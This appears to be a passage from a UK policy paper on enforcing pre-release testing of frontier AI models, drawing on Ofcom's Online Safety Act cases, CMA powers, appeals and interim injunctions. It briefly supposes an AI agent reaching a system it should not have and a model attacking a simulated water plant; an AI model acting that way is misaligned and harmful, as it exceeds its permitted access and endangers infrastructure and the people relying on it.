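The threat of prison may deter executives at a loss-making or state-backed developer where a fine may not. In *Making the paper tiger roar?*, Burrows recalls being unsure about criminal sanctions when he helped draft proposals for online safety law. He came to believe that only personal accountability for managers would change how the companies behaved.

The deterrent is weaker if executives think that nobody will ever prosecute them. Criminal liability also slows down answers. If an error could lead to prison, D's staff would want a lawyer to read every answer, and a notice with a four-day deadline leaves little time for that. Engineers might also stop volunteering tentative concerns, such as a suspicion that an agent had reached a system it should not have, which the testing body would want to hear early. The testing body could let staff mark an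 answer as provisional, and the statute could provide that an honest provisional answer is never an offence.

Personal liability might also make people reluctant to work in Britain. Bassill replies that banks have not struggled to find chief executives since their regime began. But a bank with British customers needs managers in Britain, whereas an AI researcher can often do the same job in San Francisco for the same company. Making junior engineers liable for mistakes would give them a real reason to move. Far fewer people would worry about a law that punished deliberate lies by senior managers.

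Most of D's senior managers would be in California. The extradition treaty between Britain and the United States normally requires that the conduct be a crime in both countries, punishable by at least a year in prison. US law has a close equivalent to the offence of deliberately lying to officials, but may not have one for failing to answer a British notice about an AI model. The US secretary of state also makes the final decision on extradition. In September 2026 the White House asked American companies to keep their models from AISI, so it would be unlikely to extradite an executive for complying with that request.

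An executive facing a British arrest warrant would still risk arrest when travelling to Britain or to any country that might extradite them there. D could reduce that risk by naming a manager in its London sales office who had no say over releases. The OSA's test, that the person could reasonably be expected to ensure compliance, should rule out such a choice, but officials would need to know how D actually made its decisions to challenge it.

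## How Ofcom and the CMA have used their new powers

The first duties under the OSA took effect in March 2025, and the CMA's power to fine companies for breaking consumer law began the following month. Ofcom has since opened dozens of investigations, but by October 2026 it had collected less than 2% of the fines it had imposed.

### Ofcom's investigations and fines

By October 2025, Ofcom had opened 21 investigations into the providers of 69 sites and apps, according to SCL's *Ofcom issues update on Online Safety Act investigations* (2025). By August 2026, its investigations had covered more than 100 services, according to GRC Report's *Ofcom Sets Out Enforcement Approach as UK Online Safety Regime Takes Hold*. Ofcom oversees more than 100,000 companies and can try guidance, warning letters or direct talks before investigating a company.

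Most of the fines below are for pornography sites that did not check whether visitors were adults. The dates and amounts come mainly from Ofcom's *Enforcement Programme to protect children from encountering pornographic content* (2025) and its page on the message board 4chan. MLex's *Suicide forum faces £950,000 UK online safety fine, court-block threat* (2026) gives the date of the suicide forum's fine.

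| Provider | Decision | Fine for safety failures | Fine for ignoring information notices | Time from opening the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan | 13 October 2025 | None | £20,000 | 125 days |
| Itai Tech | 19 November 2025 | £50,000 (age checks) | £5,000 | About six months |
| AVS Group | 3 December 2025 | £1 million (age checks) | £50,000 | 126 days |
| Kick Online | 11 February 2026 | £800,000 (age checks) | £30,000 | 196 days |
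| 8579 LLC | 20 February 2026 | £1.35 million (age checks) | £50,000 | 205 days |
| 4chan | 19 March 2026 | £520,000 (age checks, risk assessment, terms of service) | None | 282 days |
| Suicide forum | 13 May 2026 | £950,000 (illegal suicide content) | None | About 13 months |
| Youngtek | 26 May 2026 | £500,000 (age checks) | £100,000 | 258 days |

On 4 September, Ofcom (2026) fined another pornography provider £730,000, including £30,000 for ignoring an information notice.

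These eight providers account for about £6.2 million in fines. Ofcom penalised seven of them for ignoring notices, but those penalties totalled only £285,000, less than 5% of the total. Such low fines have not made providers answer. Ofcom's enforcement page names at least 14 pornography providers that failed to reply fully or on time.

Ignoring a notice does limited damage in these cases, because an official can visit a pornography site and see whether it asks for proof of age. A testing body could not tell from a developer's website whether an unreleased model is dangerous. It would depend much more on the developer's answers, so it would need to treat an ignored notice as more than a minor breach.

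In a letter of 6 October 2026 to the Lords Communications and Digital Committee, Ofcom said it had issued 31 fines to 11 providers, worth more than £7 million in total. Only two providers had paid, and their fines came to £135,000. One was Itai Tech, whose site used AI to make nude images of people. It paid £55,000 and blocked British users.

A fortnight later, Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told MPs that four of the sites had blocked British users and three were still running unchanged, according to the political blog Guido Fawkes, quoted by Tsai (2026) in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case*.

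### 4chan's refusal

4chan is an American message board whose users post anonymously. On 14 April 2025 Ofcom sent it an information notice asking for its assessment of the risk that users would encounter illegal content. 4chan did not reply. Ofcom opened an investigation on 10 June, and 4chan also ignored a second notice, which asked for its worldwide revenue.

Ofcom issued a provisional decision on 13 August. Two weeks later 4chan sued Ofcom in a federal court in Washington to stop the enforcement, according to Katten's *Lessons learnt from Ofcom's first enforcement of the Online Safety Act*. Ofcom still fined 4chan £20,000 in October for ignoring the notices, plus £100 a day for up to 60 days.

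The second decision, in March 2026, dealt with the site itself. Ofcom's *Investigation into 4chan and its compliance with duties to protect its users* (2025) lists fines of £450,000 for having no effective age checks, £50,000 for having no adequate risk assessment and £20,000 for terms of service that did not explain how 4chan protected users from illegal content. Ofcom gave 4chan two weeks to fix these failures. Daily penalties totalling £800 could then run until 1 June, adding up to £48,000.

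Preston Byrne, a lawyer for 4chan, says the American court has given a preliminary view of Ofcom's chances of enforcing its decisions in the United States, and that Ofcom has now admitted it cannot enforce them there. The court's remarks were *obiter dicta*, comments outside its binding decision. Ofcom's letter doesn't go as far as Byrne suggests. In it, Ofcom describes recovering money from companies with no British assets as "more complex and challenging", and says it has begun work on pursuing every unpaid fine, but gives no example of a fine recovered abroad.

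The 4chan case shows that a fine can do little against a company that has no money in Britain and does not mind losing British users. It is a good guide to how a small foreign laboratory that published its model weights for free might respond, but not to how Developer D would behave.

### A pornography provider that changed hands

On 30 July 2025, five days after the duty to check ages took effect for sites with user-uploaded pornography, Ofcom opened an investigation into 8579 LLC, which ran four such sites at the time. The company ignored an information notice that Ofcom sent in August, and Ofcom added two more of its sites to the case. In November, Ofcom provisionally found that the company had broken the law.

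On 11 February 2026, Ofcom noticed that the terms of service on four of the six sites now named a different company, Reply Buzzer Ltd. Nine days later, in its final decision, it fined 8579 LLC £1.4 million, the largest total in the table, but made no finding about two of the sites because their provider might have changed before the provisional decision. It opened a new investigation into Reply Buzzer the same day. Reply Buzzer then also ignored an information notice.

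The change may have had an ordinary commercial reason, but Ofcom still had to start again with a new company after almost seven months. A developer can also sell an AI model or transfer it to a new subsidiary. A testing statute should therefore attach any unfinished tests and restrictions to the model, so that they bind whoever takes it over.

Other providers responded better. Kick Online introduced age checks after Ofcom's provisional decision, but Ofcom still fined it. Ofcom closed a case against Trendio without a finding because the company appeared to have tried in good faith to meet the deadline.

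### X and Grok's sexualised images

Ofcom opened its best-known investigation on 12 January 2026, after reports that people were using Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make and share sexualised images of real people, including children, on the social network X. The Technology Secretary, Liz Kendall, wanted a quick result because the public and the victims "will not accept any delay", according to Roch Valley Radio's *Ofcom investigating X*.

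Nine months later, Ofcom narrowed the case to concentrate on X's duties to protect people from illegal content. It had found that some accounts could see pornography on X without proving their age, although this was not directly related to the reports about Grok. X fixed the fault immediately, and Ofcom dropped that part of the investigation without a finding. In *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), Ofcom promised another update before the end of the year. By early December, almost 11 months after opening the case, it had not issued a provisional decision.

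X has restricted Grok during the investigation, but the restrictions may not be enough. Reuters found that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

Part of the difficulty is that Parliament wrote the OSA for services where people post or search for content. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that the Act covers chatbots only if they let users interact, search the internet or produce pornography. Ofcom could investigate X because people shared the images there. When it opened the case, Ofcom was still assessing whether there was anything to investigate at xAI.

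Ofcom also began with very little evidence. In October its chair, Ian Cheshire, cited Grok as an example of a case that was hard to work out. "Until we got into the investigation, we did not know" what it had done, he told MPs, according to the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *The work of Ofcom* (2026). This is a strong argument for testing before release. A few days of tests in December 2025 might have shown that Grok would undress people in photographs, and spared Ofcom from having to reconstruct the problem afterwards.

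In May 2026, X also promised Ofcom that it would review reports of suspected hate and terrorist content faster and submit performance data every quarter for a year (Ofcom, 2026). It met the targets in the first quarter, but Ofcom still had serious concerns about how well it removed the content. The targets measured how quickly X reviewed reports, and a quick review can still lead to a bad decision. Similarly, a developer could give a testing body access to a model on the agreed day but through an interface too limited for useful testing.

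### The blocking order that Ofcom prepared

As of early December 2026, Ofcom does not appear to have asked a court to block any service. It came closest with the suicide forum, which campaigners have linked to more than 130 deaths in Britain and which was the first service Ofcom investigated under the Act. The forum claimed to block British users, but Ofcom found the block ineffective. When Ofcom fined the forum in May, it warned that it was preparing an application to have internet providers block the site.

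The forum then closed the main gap in its block, so registered users could no longer log in from Britain. According to Ofcom (2026), this ended the continuing breach that a court would need to see before making a blocking order. Ofcom considered asking for an order that would start automatically if the forum removed its block, but concluded that the Act did not allow one. The forum had not paid its fine, but Ofcom could not seek a blocking order for non-payment alone.

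In its October letter, Ofcom suggested several changes to the law. A court could make an order in advance against a service that might return, or against one that had not paid a fine. Interim orders would require only grounds to suspect a breach, urgency, and a risk of serious harm to the public interest. An order could extend to copies of a site without another hearing. Ofcom also suggested that Parliament consider letting the regulator order a provider to act immediately in urgent cases, with safeguards, because any court process is slow.

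These changes are sensible, but gaps in the law do not fully explain why Ofcom has never used the power. According to Dawes's figures, three fined sites were still running unchanged. Ofcom could already have applied for orders against them if they were still breaking the law and it could show that blocking was proportionate.

A testing statute should include the urgent power from the start. It should also let officials keep an order ready after a developer withdraws a dangerous model, so that they do not have to start again if the model returns under another name.

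### The CMA's first consumer cases

Until April 2025, the CMA had to take a company to court to enforce most consumer law. The DMCC Act now allows it to decide itself whether a company broke the rules, fine the company up to 10% of worldwide turnover and order it to compensate customers. The CMA opened its first eight cases under these powers in November 2025, against two ticket resale sites, two driving schools, a gym chain and three retailers. It was concerned about compulsory fees that appeared late in a purchase, countdown timers that put false pressure on customers, and optional extras that customers had to opt out of.

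The CMA took more than seven months to open these cases after gaining the power, whereas Ofcom opened its first investigation within weeks of the first OSA duties taking effect. But the CMA chose a good subject for a new power. Its staff could go through a checkout themselves, record each page and compare the first price with the last. All eight businesses had British customers, and a refund can roughly undo the harm to a customer who paid a hidden fee.

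Model testing has neither advantage, because a refund would not help a hospital that criminals had attacked with D's model, and the evidence of what D knew would be on D's servers. The most useful feature to copy is the CMA's power to reach a decision without going to court first.

### Critics on both sides

The internet lawyer Graham Smith writes in *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* (2026) that "no-one is happy" three years after the OSA became law. Supporters of the Act complain that Ofcom is too cautious, reads its powers too narrowly and has made little difference. The Lords Communications and Digital Committee's notice for a hearing, *The Online Safety Act* (2026), mentioned criticism of Ofcom's "slow" and "reactive" approach. Hersey, in *Will platforms see UK online safety enforcement step up a gear* (2026), asked whether Ofcom's credibility would suffer if it never used its powers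 to disrupt a service's business.

The suicide forum investigation offers the strongest case for calling Ofcom slow. In *Ofcom fines online suicide forum £950,000*, the Molly Rose Foundation, a suicide prevention charity, welcomed the fine but noted that the investigation had taken 13 months and that Ofcom had said in 2025 it would not pursue enforcement against the site.

Evidence also suggests that the Act has not yet helped children much. Reed Smith's *UK Online Safety Act 2023* reports that Ofcom found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content in the nine months after the child safety duties began, and called this "concerning". The finding does not show whether the weakness lies in the duties or in Ofcom's enforcement.

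Graham Smith quotes written evidence in which Ofcom replied that it has to consult, gather robust evidence, respect human rights and let companies respond before it decides. Cheshire added that Ofcom could not enforce rules until it had written them, which had taken a year and a half. He accepted that Ofcom had to deal with the perception that it was slow, but said it would not take "stupid" risks in important legal cases.

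Smith thinks delay was always likely when Parliament asked a regulator to write and consult on dozens of documents. He is probably right, but a testing regime could avoid much of it. A duty to give access to a frontier model before release would apply to a handful of companies, and Parliament could set out the duty in the Act itself, so officials would mainly need to write the technical terms.

Other critics think the Act already goes too far. Smith lists complaints that its scope is unclear, that platforms remove too much lawful content, that small and harmless forums are afraid to stay open, and that age checks threaten privacy. Engadget's *UK regulator fines 4chan for ignoring Online Safety Act demands* reports an objection from the US that enforcing the Act against 4chan violates Americans' freedom of speech.

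Ofcom answers the charge of overreach by saying that it regulates services only as they affect people in Britain. It kept to this with the suicide forum, where it accepted a block on British users and did not demand changes for everyone else. This is a reasonable reply, although it meant that bereaved families did not get the site closed.

Two bills in Congress, the GRANITE Act and the HOMEFRONT Act, would go beyond refusing to collect British fines. According to Preston Byrne, either would remove the legal immunity of foreign "censors" and let Americans sue them in federal court. It is unclear whether a demand to test an AI model would count as censorship under either bill. A British testing body should still expect some American developers to argue that it does, particularly if the body restricted what a model could say.

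### What would carry over to frontier developers

The payment record offers little evidence of whether large AI companies would pay fines, because Ofcom began with small, mostly overseas services that posed particular risks. In its letter, Ofcom predicts that larger firms will be more likely to pay and to have British assets that it can seize. This is plausible but untested. X has received no fine in the Grok case, and Ofcom opened its investigation of Pornhub's owner, a much bigger provider than those in the table, only in September (Ofcom, 2026).

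A small pornography site may lose little by blocking British users, and Ofcom often closes a case once a site has done so. D would lose British revenue and a foothold in a large market, so it would have more reason to comply. But if D did block British users, British hospitals would lose a useful model.

Large companies are more willing to go to court. In February 2026 Ofcom sent Meta, TikTok and X information notices asking for detailed figures on how they moderate content, including how many users had seen harmful material. The companies challenged the notices in the High Court and lost on 30 October, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog over online safety* (2026). Law360's *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands* reports that they failed to show the demands were disproportionately burdensome. Although Ofcom won, the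 ruling came about eight months after it sent the notices, and frontier developers could afford to bring similar challenges.

Cheshire told MPs that Ofcom's head of legal was one of two people facing 50 lawyers in that case, and that Meta had sued Ofcom three times. Ofcom has about 450 people working on online safety and wants more. A testing body would oversee far fewer companies and need fewer staff, but it would need both engineers who could understand frontier models and lawyers who could defend notices about them. If its testers had to stop work to write witness statements every time a developer sued, the next test would be delayed.

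Suppose the testing body sends D an information notice on day 0 and D ignores it. At the pace of the first 4chan case, officials would open an investigation on day 57, make a provisional finding on day 121 and impose a fine on day 182, five months after D's launch. 4chan's failure to reply was about as easy to prove as any breach, so a harder case would probably take longer. The fine might deter D from ignoring the next notice, but it would not get anyone access to this model. If the statute made it unlawful for D to launch before answering, D could not wait out the 30 days in silence, and officials could ask for an urgent court order as soon as D announced a release date.

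## Appeals and judicial review

The High Court ruled on Ofcom's notices to Meta, TikTok and X about eight months after Ofcom sent them. A developer with a model ready for release could not wait that long for a ruling on an order not to release it. How much a challenge would help the developer would depend on how much of the officials' decision a judge could reconsider, and on whether the order stayed in force until the judge ruled.

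### Two standards of review

Under the judicial review standard, a court decides whether a decision was lawful, rational and fair, not whether it was right. In a merits appeal, the tribunal may substitute its own decision.

The difference between judicial review and a merits appeal matters most when experts disagree. Suppose the testing body holds Developer D's model because the model successfully attacked a simulated water plant in eight of 20 attempts. D's engineers object that the simulation lacked a real plant's alarms, and that with alarms the model would have succeeded once at most. In a judicial review, the judge would consider whether officials had given D a fair chance to make this objection and had a rational basis for rejecting it. If so, the hold would stand, even if the judge suspected that D was right. A tribunal hearing a merits appeal would listen to both sides' experts and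 decide which estimate was better, and it could lift the hold itself.

Officials get less leeway on questions of law, because the court decides for itself what an Act means, even in a judicial review. If officials misread the statute's definition of a frontier model, a judge could overrule them even if the test results were very worrying. The law firm Baker McKenzie similarly notes that some challenges under the OSA may depend on what the Act means rather than on whether Ofcom acted irrationally.

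When a company wins a judicial review, the court usually quashes the original decision and officials decide again. They may reach the same result with better reasons.

### The routes under existing statutes

| Decision | Who hears the challenge | What they can reconsider | Does a challenge suspend the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSA: final decision on a breach, or a fine | Upper Tribunal | Lawfulness | The appeal section does not provide for it |
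| OSA: information notice | High Court | Lawfulness | Only if the court orders it |
| DMCC Act: designation or conduct requirement | Competition Appeal Tribunal | Lawfulness | Only if the tribunal directs it |
| DMCC Act: fine | Competition Appeal Tribunal | Whether a fine is appropriate, and how much | Yes |
| FSMA: fine | Upper Tribunal | The whole matter | Yes |
| FSMA: urgent restriction on a firm | Upper Tribunal | The evidence, but it sends the decision back | Only if the tribunal directs it |
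| Safety law: improvement notice | Employment tribunal | The facts and the terms of the notice | Yes |
| Safety law: prohibition notice | Employment tribunal | The facts and the terms of the notice | Only if the tribunal directs it |

Under the *Online Safety Act 2023*, the Upper Tribunal can only dismiss an appeal, or quash Ofcom's decision and send it back. Companies that lose these appeals generally will not have to pay Ofcom's costs, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The Act's appeal sections do not cover information notices, so companies have to challenge those in the High Court.

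Section 103 of the DMCC Act also applies judicial review principles to the CMA's digital markets decisions, including decisions not to act. If a testing statute used similar wording, a hospital or a campaign group might be able to challenge officials' refusal to hold back a dangerous model.

Fines get a fuller review. Under section 114 of the Enterprise Act, the Competition Appeal Tribunal can cancel or reduce a fine but cannot increase it. The company has 28 days to apply and does not have to pay until the case ends. The original DMCC bill applied judicial review to fines too, but ministers changed this in November 2023, and MPs later rejected an attempt by peers to change it back.

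A company can still challenge a finding that it broke a conduct requirement only by judicial review. If the CMA instead finds that the company abused a dominant position under older competition law, the company can appeal on the merits, as Henderson Chambers' *A new legal dawn for big tech in the UK* (2025) points out. Google could therefore get a fuller review of a finding of abuse than of a finding that it broke its new rules on search.

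The financial regulators' decisions get the most thorough rehearing. When a firm or individual refers a fine to the Upper Tribunal, the judges can consider evidence that the regulator never saw and decide what the penalty should be. In June 2025 the tribunal upheld the Financial Conduct Authority's ban on Jes Staley, a former chief executive of Barclays, but cut his fine from £1.8 million to £1.1 million.

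### Evidence that emerges after a notice

In April 2013 safety inspectors visited a Chevron installation in the North Sea and concluded that corrosion had made the stairways to its helicopter deck unsafe. One of them served a prohibition notice. Chevron removed the metalwork in July and sent it for testing. All of it passed except one panel, which an inspector had damaged by hitting it with a fire axe. The employment tribunal cancelled the notice, but it would have upheld a modified version if it had not had the test results.

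In *HM Inspector of Health and Safety v Chevron North Sea Limited* (2018), the inspector argued that the tribunal should have considered only what he knew, or should have known, when he served the notice. The English Court of Appeal had taken that view in a 2015 case, but the UK Supreme Court unanimously rejected it. Lady Black reasoned that the appeal is against the notice, not the inspector's opinion, so the tribunal must find out whether the risk existed when the notice was served. She added that inspectors, who often have to decide urgently, might feel freer to act if a tribunal could correct their mistakes.

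Her approach would suit frontier models, because early test results are often provisional. Suppose testers order a hold and discover a week later that the model had access to files containing the answers. D could use this to have the hold cancelled, even though the testers had acted reasonably. The testing body could equally rely on later tests that confirmed the danger.

Fixing the model would not help D in the appeal, because the tribunal would judge the model as it was on the day of the hold. D would instead have to show officials that it had fixed the problem. The statute should also let officials withdraw a hold they realise was a mistake. Safety inspectors cannot withdraw a prohibition notice that has taken immediate effect, so even if they accept the company's evidence, they have to leave the matter to a tribunal.

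### Orders that stay in force during an appeal

An improvement notice gives a company a deadline to fix a breach of safety law, and an appeal suspends it automatically. A prohibition notice stays in force during an appeal unless the tribunal directs otherwise. Ignoring a prohibition notice is a crime even if the tribunal later finds that there was never any risk, so winning an appeal would not excuse D for launching during a hold.

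An access notice looks more like an improvement notice, because it requires D to act by a set date. But like a hold, it should stay in force during an appeal, because otherwise D could launch the model before testing began. Fines can be suspended during an appeal, because late payment puts nobody in danger. The Competition Appeal Tribunal's *About the Tribunal* describes the same distinction in its own cases, where an appeal suspends a penalty but not other decisions, unless the tribunal orders otherwise.

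Under financial services law, the Upper Tribunal can suspend an urgent restriction on a firm only if it is satisfied that doing so would not harm the people the restriction protects. A testing statute could use similar wording, so that the developer would have to show that an early launch was safe, not just that the delay was expensive.

### The test for an interim injunction

If a statute has no rule on suspension, a company can ask the High Court for an interim injunction, a temporary order that lasts until the final ruling. A case about FTDI, a chip company registered in Scotland, shows how hard such injunctions are to get when the government cites national security. In November 2024 the government used the National Security and Investment Act to order FTDI's majority owner, a holding company backed by the Chinese state, to sell its 80.2% stake. The owner applied for judicial review and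 asked the court to suspend the order until it ruled.

The High Court explained the test for temporarily suspending an order in *FTDI Holding Ltd v Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster* (2025). The claimant must first show there is a serious question to be tried, which is a fairly low bar. The court then considers whether money could compensate either side for the harm caused by a wrong temporary decision. If not, it weighs the harm from suspending the order against the harm from leaving it in force. In cases against public bodies, it gives weight to the public interest in letting officials enforce the law as they understand it.

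The government argued for a stricter test, under which the claimant would have to show a strong case from the start. The judges rejected that as a general rule but still refused the injunction, because money could partly compensate the owner for a forced sale, while nothing could compensate the public for a greater security risk. They also expected to decide the whole case before the owner had to take any irreversible step towards a sale.

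That last reason would not apply to D. A hold might expire before the full hearing, so refusing an injunction would in practice decide the case. Granting one could also decide it, because if D published the model's weights, no later ruling could recall them. If the model ran only on D's own servers, the court would have more room to compromise. It could let D launch the model without its code-execution tools, or only to existing business customers, and require D to switch the model off if D lost the case.

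### Proportionality and the right to property

The Human Rights Act 1998 protects the property of companies as well as individuals. A public body can interfere with it only if the interference is lawful and proportionate. British courts break proportionality into four questions:

1. Is the aim important enough to justify limiting the right?
2. Is the measure rationally connected to that aim?
3. Could a less intrusive measure have worked without unacceptably compromising the aim?
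4. Does the benefit outweigh the harm to the people affected?

The court answers these questions itself rather than only asking whether officials acted rationally. But it must give special weight to the judgement of officials with relevant expertise, as the Court of Appeal explained in *L1T FM Holdings Limited v Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster* (2025). In national security cases, judges have acknowledged that the two approaches differ little in practice.

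That case concerned LetterOne, an investment group whose ultimate owners were Russian. The government ordered it to sell Upp, a British broadband company in which it had invested £143.7 million. LetterOne complained that buyers offered less than Upp was worth because they knew it had to sell. The judges dismissed its claim for compensation. LetterOne had sold Upp on the open market and kept the proceeds, and human rights law does not guarantee full market value in every case.

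A 30-day hold would be much milder, because D would keep its model and could sell it later. A court would probably treat the hold as a control on how D used its property. Such controls do not normally require compensation, even if they cause heavy losses.

D's best argument would be that a less intrusive measure, such as launching the model without its hacking tools, would have worked. Officials should therefore record why they rejected the alternatives. According to the High Court in *LetterOne v SSBEIS* (2024), officials had compared a forced sale with a package of milder measures, including an independent auditor and limits on LetterOne's access to Upp's sites and data. A testing body could prepare a shorter comparison within a day.

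### Reasons and secret evidence

FTDI's owner also complained that the order did not explain why the government had made it. The High Court agreed in *FTDI Holding Limited v Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster* (2025), describing the stated reasons as "largely formulaic" and finding that the government had broken the Act. But the order remained valid because the minister's briefing papers contained proper reasons.

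D would need better protection, because it can't remove a danger that officials have not described. A testing statute could make a hold lapse after 48 hours unless officials tell D which capability worries them, how they tested it and what they found.

The government also relied on evidence that FTDI's owner never saw. Under the Justice and Security Act 2013, the High Court can hold a closed hearing without the claimant or its lawyers. Security-cleared lawyers called special advocates represent the claimant's interests there, but once they have seen the secret evidence they cannot normally discuss the case with the claimant. The judges then write a closed judgment alongside the public one. FTDI's owner objected that nobody had told it which infrastructure FTDI's chips could endanger, or how. The court held that the owner had received enough information to respond.

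Closed evidence should play a smaller part in disputes about models. Intelligence that a particular criminal group planned to use the developer's model might have to stay secret, but the model's test results should not. The hardest material to handle would be test questions that the developer could use to train its model. The court could show these to a few named lawyers and outside experts who promised not to pass them on, as the Competition Appeal Tribunal does with business secrets.

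### Developer D challenges a 30-day hold

Suppose the testing body orders a 30-day hold on day 0, and on day 3 D asks a court to cancel it. The table compares how the challenge would proceed at the pace of the FTDI case and under a faster procedure that Parliament could create.

| Step | At the pace of the FTDI case | Faster procedure |
|---|---|---|
| D files its claim | Day 3 | Day 3 |
| First hearing | Day 6 | Day 5 |
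| Decision on interim relief | Day 48 | Day 10 |
| The hold expires | Day 30 | Day 30 |
| Final ruling | Day 237 | Day 24 |

At the slower pace, the hold would expire before D got a decision on either interim relief or the claim itself, so it would make no difference to this launch whether the final hearing was a judicial review or a merits appeal. The comparison slightly understates how quickly the High Court can act, since it can hear an urgent application within hours. In the FTDI case, a quick decision was less necessary because the government postponed the owner's first deadline, and both sides needed time to prepare for the closed hearing.

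The faster procedure shows how much the interim decision matters. If each day's delay costs D £10 million, a final win on day 24 would save six days, or £60 million. A merits appeal that doubled D's chance of winning from 20% to 40% would therefore be worth an extra £12 million on average. Interim relief on day 10 would save 20 days, or £200 million, so even a one-in-ten chance of getting it would be worth £20 million on average.

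A court would still refuse most applications, because a launch could put the public at risk before anyone had settled the facts. But a quick hearing would expose an obvious mistake, such as a hold on the wrong version of the model. Parliament could require a hearing within seven days and a final ruling before the hold expired. The court would need a judge available at short notice, and perhaps an independent technical adviser. Employment tribunals can already appoint expert assessors to help with safety appeals.

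### The arguments over merits appeals

The main argument for merits appeals is that model testing is a young science. A badly configured tool or an unrealistic simulation can produce a convincing but wrong result, and judicial review may leave the mistake in place if officials behaved reasonably. A developer with a product worth billions at stake could fairly want someone independent to check whether the model was dangerous. Officials might also test more carefully if they knew a tribunal would examine their methods.

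Critics often say that merits appeals cause delay, but judicial review can also be slow. The data protection regulator fined TikTok £12.7 million in April 2023, and more than three years later the company was still contesting a preliminary issue, according to Monckton Chambers' *Information Commissioner secures significant victory against TikTok* (2026). That issue was about the regulator's legal powers, and a court would also have to decide it in a judicial review. The FTDI case was a judicial review, and it took almost eight months even after the judges had agreed to speed it up.

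A better objection is that judges may lack the expertise to choose between two teams of AI engineers, and so may prefer the more confident witness. D could afford to hire the most persuasive ones. D might also keep its best evidence from the testers and produce it at the appeal. The tribunal could discourage this by refusing evidence that officials had asked for and D had withheld without good reason.

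In the LetterOne case, the High Court held that decisions on national security should rest with people whom voters can remove. This is a good argument for letting a minister decide how much risk the public should bear, but a weaker one for letting AISI's engineers decide, because nobody elects them.

Judicial review suits a first, short hold better than a merits appeal does. Officials order such a hold because their tests are unfinished, so a tribunal deciding the merits would have to work from the same incomplete results. The case for a merits appeal is much stronger once officials renew a hold or withdraw a model indefinitely, because the tests should be complete by then and D's losses keep growing. Fines should also get a merits appeal, since the public is no less safe while a tribunal decides how much D should pay.
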